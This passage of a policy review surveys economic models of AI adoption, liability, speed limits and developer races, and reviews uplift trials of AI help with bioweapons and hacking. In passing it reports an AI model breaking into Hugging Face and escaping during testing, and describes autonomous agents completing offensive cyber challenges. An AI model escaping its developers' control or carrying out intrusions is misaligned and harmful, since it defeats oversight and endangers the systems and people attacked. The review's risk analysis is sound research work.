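Acemoglu and Lensman find that when damages are large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. In the sector with δ = 1.2, raising gN from 3% to 4% doubles the present value of the net damage from 1,000 to 2,000, because the damage also grows faster. The expected yearly cost of switching rises from 26.7 to 36.7, which exceeds the gain of 33.3, so the sector should wait.

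Faster growth also makes a short delay less important. Waiting a year loses 33.3 in either case, but output of 100 a year is worth 5,000 in total if it grows at 3% and 10,000 if it grows at 4%.

Over time, faster growth also widens the quality gap, which makes switching more attractive. This opposing effect can dominate for a while, but after some date faster growth always reduces adoption. As gN approaches ρ, adoption falls to zero.

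In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman let damages range from one to five times output and start with a 20% belief in a disaster, which they chose by doubling a median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts. If no disaster occurs, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8%. The second figure deserves little weight as a forecast because the calculation divides by the gap between the growth rate and the 4% discount rate. That gap is only 0.2 percentage points, so a small change in either rate would greatly change the result. The model also breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it cannot describe an economy whose growth AI raises by more than a few percentage points.

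The result depends on the assumption that damage grows as fast as the technology's quality. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman hold damages constant instead, and faster growth then speeds up adoption. The same reversal occurs in sectors where damages are smaller than output. Which assumption fits AI probably depends on the type of misuse. A better hacking model can break into more systems. But once a model is good enough to help somebody start a pandemic, further improvement may not make the pandemic much worse, although it could let less skilled people start one.

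### Taxes and temporary bans on use

Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. For their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a company's own share of the damage is the square root of δ. Under that assumption, about 39% of sectors in the example at μ = 0.2 would adopt, when only 17% should.

A tax can correct this if it differs between sectors. The right yearly tax is the expected damage that the company would otherwise ignore, μλη(δ − γ)QN/(ρ − gN), where γ is the part of δ that the company bears. If δ is 2 and the company bears 1.2, the tax is 40 a year. This is more than the 33.3 the company would gain by switching, so it waits, as it should.

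Regulators may not know enough to set a tax for every sector, but a uniform tax has the serious weakness that it delays all companies without changing which adopt first, and those are the companies with the least to lose themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. If the sectors most dangerous to society are the safest for their owners, the best uniform tax keeps every sector out until a certain date and then lets them all in. In the numerical example (again with a fixed quality gap), that date comes when the belief has fallen to 10%, when the ideal policy would admit only half the sectors.

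Acemoglu and Lensman propose instead barring the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and leaving other sectors unrestricted. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation if companies bear less than the full damage. Such a rule restricts use, and they compare it with the high-risk categories in the EU AI Act. The regulator must still be able to rank sectors by danger, but a ranking is easier to obtain than the figures for a set of taxes.

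Their rules treat a sector's use as all or nothing, so they do not distinguish a chemist who uses AI to find drugs from one who uses it to find poisons. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation prevents misuse. If a rule halved the damage in every sector without reducing output, the share that should adopt at μ = 0.2 would rise from one in six to five in six. The best policy therefore depends heavily on how well safeguards and screening work, which the model takes as given.

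The model is even less informative about a ban on building AI, because it assumes that the new technology's quality grows at gN regardless of the law. Delaying its use therefore sacrifices relatively little, since the technology keeps improving while nobody uses it. A development ban would stop that improvement. If the ban froze the new technology's quality in the example while the old technology's quality kept growing at 1%, the old technology would catch up after about 40 years.

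In this model, a technology that no sector uses is also harmless, which is Howard's premise. Because the model leaves out theft, it overstates how well delaying adoption protects people compared with a development ban. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society is risk-neutral, and they acknowledge that risk aversion matters a great deal in Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction.

### If people learn only by using it

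At a belief of 40%, nobody in the example uses the new technology, yet the belief still falls to 20% in ten years. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead uses a two-period model in which people discover that a technology is harmful only through its use, and wider use makes this discovery more likely. Under this assumption, a ban on use would keep the belief at 40%, and there would be no reason to end the temporary ban.

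Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it may also cause damage of 3, and that society values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Without any learning, it should use AI only if the chance of damage is below one in three. If society can withdraw AI after the first period, full use is worthwhile up to a chance of about 49%, because one bad period reveals the truth and the benefits continue if the news is good. (The condition as printed in the manuscript has a minus sign where the payoffs give a plus. The 49% uses the plus.)

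If adoption is irreversible, society can't escape the harm after learning of it. Full use is then best only if the probability of harm is below about 21%. Above that, society should start with partial use. If the probability is one in three, for example, half of full use is best.

Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he regards as familiar from earlier information technology. For these harms, his assumption that people learn about them through use seems more realistic than Acemoglu and Lensman's, since the effects of social media on politics were discovered only after people began using it. His assumption is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, where Tegmark's objection to trial and error applies and where years without an attack may show only that nobody capable has tried. A developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing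 it. A test of uplift on volunteers is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption because it can reveal a danger before the model is put to use, though somebody must first build the model.

### Approval, testing and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer who chooses how far a new algorithm departs from existing ones. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. The developer suffers from those effects as much as any one household does but ignores the harm to everyone else, so it chooses too much novelty.

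If nobody can test the algorithm before an irreversible release, a legal limit on novelty is enough to produce the best outcome. Of these models' results, this one comes closest to supporting a ban on development above a set level. The case is weaker when a trial on a small group can reveal the harm, because a limit on novelty does not stop developers from testing too rarely or keeping harmful products on the market. The ideal level of novelty can even be higher than an unregulated developer would choose, because a careful society can try something risky and withdraw it if it proves harmful.

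Requiring official approval for release also fails to stop the developer from building something too risky, because an approved product can still do some harm that falls mostly on other people. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, unlimited liability works best. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has the same reasons for caution as society, so it will be as careful in building, testing and releasing as society would want, without a regulator telling it to.

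Liability deters a company less when the company would go bankrupt before paying for all the harm it caused. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a model that has a 0.1% yearly chance of enabling a catastrophe worth $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, ten times the revenue. But if the company can lose no more than a year's revenue, its expected payment is only $10 million, so it will release the model. Guerreiro and colleagues cap liability at revenue and find that developers then release too readily at first. Adding compulsory tests brings the outcome close to the best one. This result depends on the assumption that the harm also affects the developer directly, which gives it a reason to withdraw a dangerous product even after liability has taken all its revenue.

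Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

The revision adds disagreement about risk, of the kind that divided Ball and Tegmark. Developers are more optimistic than the regulator, which cannot observe their beliefs. Liability now fails even without a cap, because a developer who is sure nothing will go wrong expects to pay nothing. A tax on expected harm would have to correct for each developer's optimism, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. In this version, the regulator's best policy is either to allow release or to require a trial with a limited number of users, and then to approve or withdraw the product based on the results.

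This result is compatible with the earlier finding that approval is not enough, because the two versions begin at different stages. In the 2023 version, the developer chooses what to build, and approval fails because the developer chooses badly, while the 2026 version begins after the developer has designed the algorithm. The newer result therefore supports release rules for existing systems but leaves open whether companies should build such systems. "Best" also means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong and the developer is right, the procedure blocks a useful product.

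Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as a real trial of this kind. Such a trial can show what an AI model can do, but it provides less information about misuse because the organisations a developer selects are unlikely to include anyone planning an attack. In their economic model, harm is also proportional to the number of users, which fits political polarisation better than a weapon that one user could build.

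*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to liability. In its model, researchers divide their effort between two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful, and people again learn about harm only through use. Gans finds that forbidding adoption or research can leave society worse off than making people pay for harm, and he prefers liability to prior restrictions in many cases. One reason is that further research can make a harmful technology worth using. Suppose one technology has advanced by one step and does harm worth one and a half steps, while its rival has not advanced. The harmful technology isn't worth using yet, but it would be after another step. If the chance that the rival is also harmful exceeds one third, society should put most of its researchers on the technology it already knows to be harmful.

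Development bans can stop a technology at its least attractive stage, a drawback that the other models leave out. But Gans assumes that the harm is never worth more than two steps of progress, so enough progress always outweighs it. In the basic version of his model, the harm also doesn't grow as the technology's quality improves. Those assumptions are reasonable for leaded petrol or refrigerants, two of his historical examples. The argument fails for a catastrophe that no improvement in the product could make up for, and so does liability if the company cannot pay.

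### A limit on speed

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by use with learning by waiting. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The scale can represent deployment or development, so a limit on it can represent a restriction on use or on building. The technology is good or bad for society, and nobody knows which, though the company may know more than the regulator. The company is also more willing to gamble than the regulator, either because others bear more of the harm or because it captures more of the gains.

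The regulator first works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it ran the company itself with only public information. That pace becomes the legal maximum, which the regulator revises as news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. If the company privately receives bad news and slows down, society gains, because the company minds the danger less than society does, so anything that worries it should worry society more.

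They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator will never want to abandon later, assuming the technology has a finite number of levels. Under a fixed ten-year ban, the regulator would have a reason to end it early if the evidence turned favourable after five years, and companies would plan on that.

A limit that allows no growth is a development ban, and it can be the right choice for a time. Waiting might bring new information. It might also give people time to build defences, a possibility that Koh and Sanguanmoo add in an extension. But if scaling up is the only source of information, a complete halt makes sense only when the harm from even a small step would outweigh the value of the information gained.

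The proof assumes that the company never profits from harm to society, although it may care too little about that harm. This leaves a gap for obedient AI, because someone who wants to use AI to seize power would profit from the harm. Such an owner might scale up to the limit precisely because private tests had shown how dangerous the system was. The limit would still cap how far the owner could scale, but the proof's guarantee would no longer hold.

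Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments had come too early, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without those systems causing significant harm.

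## Economic models of delay, growth and rivalry between developers

The models of adoption treat a disaster as lost output, which extra output elsewhere can offset. Extinction needs different treatment because no amount of output can compensate people who have died. Several researchers have therefore put a value on life and asked how much risk to life faster growth could justify. They are mostly concerned with loss of control over AI, though some of their calculations also apply to misuse.

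### How much risk growth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and a typical estimate for the value of a year of life is $250,000, so v is about 6. Suppose AI adds 10% a year to consumption. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12% of consumption, so society should never start. At 1% the loss is 6%, so it should.

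How long a society should run the AI depends on its risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are. At γ = 2, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing has a ceiling. If the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a society with γ = 1 would run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. A society with γ = 2 would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

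In a second version, the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. The highest acceptable risk is then

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is the total wellbeing of everyone alive now and later, discounted over time. For γ = 2 and Jones's other figures, U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g), where m is the yearly death rate and 0.01 is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Growth of 2% and a death rate of 1% give a score of 325. Raising growth to 10% gives 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%.

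| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth adds so little at γ = 2 because a year of life today already scores 6 out of a possible 7. This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, which add years instead of spending. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk about sixfold. Some of that increase comes from a larger population, because Jones holds the birth rate constant. The case for accepting a serious risk therefore depends mainly on medicine. If the limited tools that Aguirre favours could produce the same medical advances, a ban on more powerful systems would give up much less.

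Jones is concerned with misaligned superintelligence, but in his calculations he treats a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people would disagree. Under this assumption, a misuse disaster with a 20% chance of killing 5% of humanity is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.

The same scores can also be used to evaluate a restriction on AI use. If a restriction reduced growth with AI from 10% to 8%, the score at γ = 2 would fall from 341.7 to 340, so the restriction would be worthwhile if it cut the expected share of people killed by more than half a percentage point. If it also delayed the medical gains, it would have to prevent far more deaths.

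### When slower growth adds risk

Jones assumes that a society without AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop this assumption. Nuclear weapons already exist, and people who stop developing technology must go on living with them. This is state risk, which depends on the technology a society has and builds up for as long as it has it. In a January 2025 presentation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the total as

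X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where δ(A) is the yearly risk at technology level A and Ȧ is the speed of progress at that level. Faster progress means less time at each level. If a dangerous stage has a yearly risk of 0.5% and lasts 40 years, the chance of surviving it is about 82%. At twice the speed it is about 90%. A permanent halt keeps the yearly risk constant, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero, however small that risk is.

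Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them as they get richer. Faster growth can therefore bring forward a period of lower risk if governments respond well. But if safety policy improves on a fixed timetable regardless of technology, faster growth can raise the total risk.

The conclusion is also weaker for transition risk, the danger of developing something whose effects nobody yet knows. Speed does not directly change the total risk if each discovery carries a fixed risk, but it can add risk if running several dangerous experiments at once is worse than running them in sequence. A permanent halt would remove transition risk. Considering both kinds of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in a December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may well be high.

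Their 2024 result is about faster growth in every sector, so it doesn't settle whether to ban AI in particular. A government could stop one dangerous line of research and still fund vaccines. Loss of control over a first superintelligence is largely a transition risk, which favours a ban. Misuse is closer to state risk, because once anyone can download a model that helps make a weapon, the danger recurs every year until defences catch up. A ban before such a model existed would avoid this danger, but a later one would leave existing copies in use and might slow work on the defences.

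### Deaths during a delay

Waiting also means that people die whom superintelligence could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when a launch would give people alive today the most expected years. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could give them 1,400 by holding death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching adds to life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

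An average doesn't show who loses so that others can gain. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would also pass this test, since the average would be 42 years (3% of 1,400).

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The expected years of life from launching after t years are

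E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the years people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years that follow. Waiting is worthwhile as long as r × p exceeds m₀(1 − p) − m₁, where p is the remaining risk.

For example, suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses about 2% of people. The best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years.

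The 2.5% is one divided by 40. It gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter, because death rates will rise as today's population ages, but it is still years, not months.

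In this model, never launching is best only if the risk is very high and hardly falls. With no safety progress, the risk has to exceed 97%, or about 44% if people value each year 3% less than the one before. Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify much longer delays if waiting made extinction less likely.

His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it. His case for a short pause rests on his expectation that safety research will speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% for the next year and at only 5% after that. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years, the combined length of the two faster phases.

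This favours a release rule over a development ban, because researchers cannot study a system if building it is banned. But the fast phases are assumptions, and the pause may be dangerous. Bostrom suggests that AI close to this level could spread bioweapons or set off a major war. If the yearly death rate doubled once the system was ready, the best pause in the same scenario would fall from 1.3 years to less than seven months, because in the model a successful launch ends the extra danger. A system can also escape during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and even one that follows instructions could be misused by its owner or a thief.

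In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, but people could misuse a successful system in any later year. If misuse added a 1% yearly chance of universal death, life expectancy after a successful launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 93, and the highest acceptable launch risk would fall from 97% to 57%. At 2.5% a year, launching would bring no gain.

### Why competing developers hurry

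No single decision-maker sets the pace of AI today. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a takeoff, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over any rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5.

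Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan measures the benefit as the cut in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, and a developer will accept the month only if that cut is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the developer requires a cut of about 8.3 percentage points. A single rule for all three developers, chosen to maximise their joint profits, requires a cut of only r, or 0.25 percentage points.

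Shared risk accounts for a small part of the difference. A reckless developer endangers three businesses but counts only the loss of its own, which raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.75. Competition for the prize adds the other 7.5, because a developer that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning. If all three slow down together, one of them still wins, so the group loses nothing.

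| What drives the developers | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition and shared risk | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Competition only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Shared risk only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The effects of the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the harm has, in effect, three times as much reason to pursue the prize, so removing either force greatly slows the race. The probability of catastrophe falls further, to 4.1%, if the common rule also makes every developer devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%.

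If one developer alone adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, because they still have a prize to win and ignore most of the harm they might do. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Most of that reduction comes from removing one of three sources of danger, which would lower the probability to about 61% even if the rivals did not react.

The model's inputs of 18 months and 75% come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets κ so that competing developers choose to spend 50%. If the probability starts at 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone outside the industry, so 69 months is the best pace for the developers, not for society.

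Gan treats the danger as loss of control, and several results would change if it were misuse. In the model, each month of delay is valuable because of safety research inside the companies. Without such learning, slower development only prolongs exposure to the danger, and neither racing developers nor a common rule would slow development. For delay to help against misuse, the learning would have to include better safeguards and defences outside the companies. The model also treats serving customers as harmless, but much misuse would begin there, and a slower developer has more computing power left for customers. The model further assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff.

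Gan finds that if all developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. But attackers could read the same findings. Having two developers instead of three cuts the probability of catastrophe in the model to 53%, but it leaves fewer developers in control of obedient AI.

### When rivals restrain themselves

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one pace and keeps to it, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously. Firms can develop at a speed of at most 1, and safety improves at speed g. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

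The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. The effective hazard summarizes the danger along the racing path. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth both firms get from racing instead of keeping pace with safety, firms that start level with safety cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, endless racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these two values, either racing or restraint can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

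In the middle range, both firms prefer restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. The threat of returning to a race can then enforce an agreement without a government. Secrecy weakens that threat, because a firm can build a lead with an internal model before its rival finds out. If discovery takes too long, restraint breaks down. A rule that made firms disclose their internal capabilities could therefore slow development without limiting its speed directly.

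These results fit misuse if "safety" means how well prepared institutions are, which is one of Fudenberg and Koh's own readings. But the firms hold back because a disaster would ruin them both. A terrorist attack carried out with one company's model might leave its competitors in business, and an owner planning to seize power would expect to profit, so the results fit these cases less well.

### A permanent ban, a pause or a speed limit

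Jones's scores can also compare a permanent ban with a pause. Suppose the one-time risk is 10% today and would fall to 3% after ten years of safety work, with ordinary growth in the meantime. At γ = 2 the scores are:

| Policy | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permanent ban | 325 | 325 |
| Launch now at 10% risk | 308 | 412 |
| Launch in ten years at 3% risk | 328 | 420 |

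The pause does best in both columns. The permanent ban would do better if the risk after ten years were still above 4% in the first column or 28% in the second. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore need a reason to think that the risk will stay high, as well as evidence that it is high now. Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause. A correction in August 2025 likewise showed that some pause is best in certain cases.

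Ending a pause may be difficult. Bostrom points out that each new group of leaders may extend it if they are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades. He also warns that an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military and make a coup easier. None of these models includes the risk of a coup, which matters particularly for obedient AI.

A speed limit avoids a fixed end date, but in Gan's model it has to be very strict to achieve most of the reduction in the probability of catastrophe. At first, the common rule allows so little capability research that it is close to a development ban. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

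Even the strict rule limits research but not chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After five years each developer would have about a thousand times its initial computing power, so one that broke the rule then could advance much faster than one that broke it in the first year.

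## Trials of how much AI helps an attacker and what safeguards cost

The economic models assume values for how much AI adds to the harm that malicious people can do and how much of that harm safeguards can prevent without disrupting legitimate work. Researchers have begun to measure both in experiments on misuse by customers, mostly in biology and hacking. These experiments have little bearing on loss of control or misuse by a system's owner.

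An uplift trial gives the same task to people with AI and people without it. The comparison group usually keeps ordinary internet access, so the trial measures what AI adds to a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity it estimates. The trials so far show this ambiguity, since a fourfold gain may refer to the accuracy of written answers in one trial and the odds of producing a workable plan in another.

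### What people achieved with AI

The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew what to produce but not how, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

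In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems that require only a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compares laboratory protocols that non-experts wrote using AI with those non-experts wrote using the internet alone.

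For hacking, AISI commissioned a trial from the research institute RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, set 157 people three simulated attacks and gave half of them AI. (The lead researcher is Jair Aguirre, not the physicist Anthony Aguirre.)

| Trial | Task | Result with AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
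| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI | Ratio between 0.24 and 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| AISI | Written laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Simulated cyberattacks | On the easiest attack, completion rose 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users | Generally not statistically significant |

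The laboratory result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Only nine people finished the three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The group with AI did better on other measures in the same trial, including 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models of mid-2025 therefore seem likely to give novices a modest benefit and unlikely to give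 them a very large one.

If the number of successful attacks changed in proportion to success in the laboratory, the central estimate would mean 42% more of them, and the range would run from 26% fewer to 162% more. A ban would then prevent nearly four times as much harm at the top of the range as at the centre, and would increase harm at the bottom.

The risk of an outbreak probably does not rise in proportion to how much AI helps with laboratory work, though. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely. That is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it is consistent with the fact that an attacker has to do much more than laboratory work.

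### Why good answers are weaker evidence than laboratory work

AI improves performance much more on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3, a model used in the laboratory trial, had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But novices given such a model did not gain a virologist's skill in the laboratory.

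One reason is that experts write the test questions. A question in precise technical language already contains much of the expertise needed to answer it, while a novice with a failing experiment may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

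Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, so participants with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

AISI reports more success among novices in its internal laboratory studies. With AI, they could succeed at hard tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to do so. Hong and colleagues found no such relation between use and success. Neither finding settles whether using AI more makes success more likely, because participants chose how much to use the models.

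*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller study, identifies the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely point of failure and a possible place for controls. This supports Ball's preference for physical choke points, at least while people still have to operate the equipment. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so they did not test how well such controls work.

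The written tests still matter. AISI's figure is a ratio of odds, so if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the AI group had. Someone with a feasible protocol can hire or deceive a person with more practical skill. But a feasible plan is only one of several requirements for an attack, and a policy that treats a test score as the probability of an attack will exaggerate the danger.

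### A hacking trial that dated within months

Hacking requires no laboratory work, but in the RAND trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

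Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026, which act by themselves instead of advising a person. With simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, the agents solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. People using 2025 chatbots had failed the harder challenges with eight hours to work on them.

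The earlier trial measured how well a person could use an AI's advice. When the AI does the work itself, the user's skill hardly affects the result, so a null finding from a year earlier is no longer reassuring. However, nobody was defending the test targets by detecting intruders or repairing weaknesses. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also help defenders, which such contests don't measure.

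Competition results are similar but harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a contest in which 120 AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI-assisted ones may have been stronger to begin with.

AI may come to help with biological attacks as it has with hacking, though to a lesser extent. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly do biological design work on their own and let experts test far more designs. The 2025 laboratory trial studied novices using chatbots, so it did not measure either effect.

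### Developers' tests of the strongest models

Developers run these tests for a different reason, to decide what to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. This standard is cautious because the company must find evidence that a model is safe.

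Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers a model released in June in two forms. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available to vetted partners. Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model could not replace the specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to making new weapons, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

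These judgements rest on trials with small groups. In a chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the comparison group, but says the plans, while plausible on paper, ran into practical problems the model could not solve. In a biology trial, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

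In another exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an AI specialist, used AI to try to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs, and expert graders estimated that the pairs had done in 16 hours what would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days. No pair worked without AI for comparison, so the time saved is an estimate, though a large one. AI gave generalists the knowledge to match specialists in defending a crop, and a ban would withhold that knowledge from defenders as well as attackers.

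Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. In a review of the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urges the company to run larger trials with people, develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. All three seem necessary for a regulator to rely on the results.

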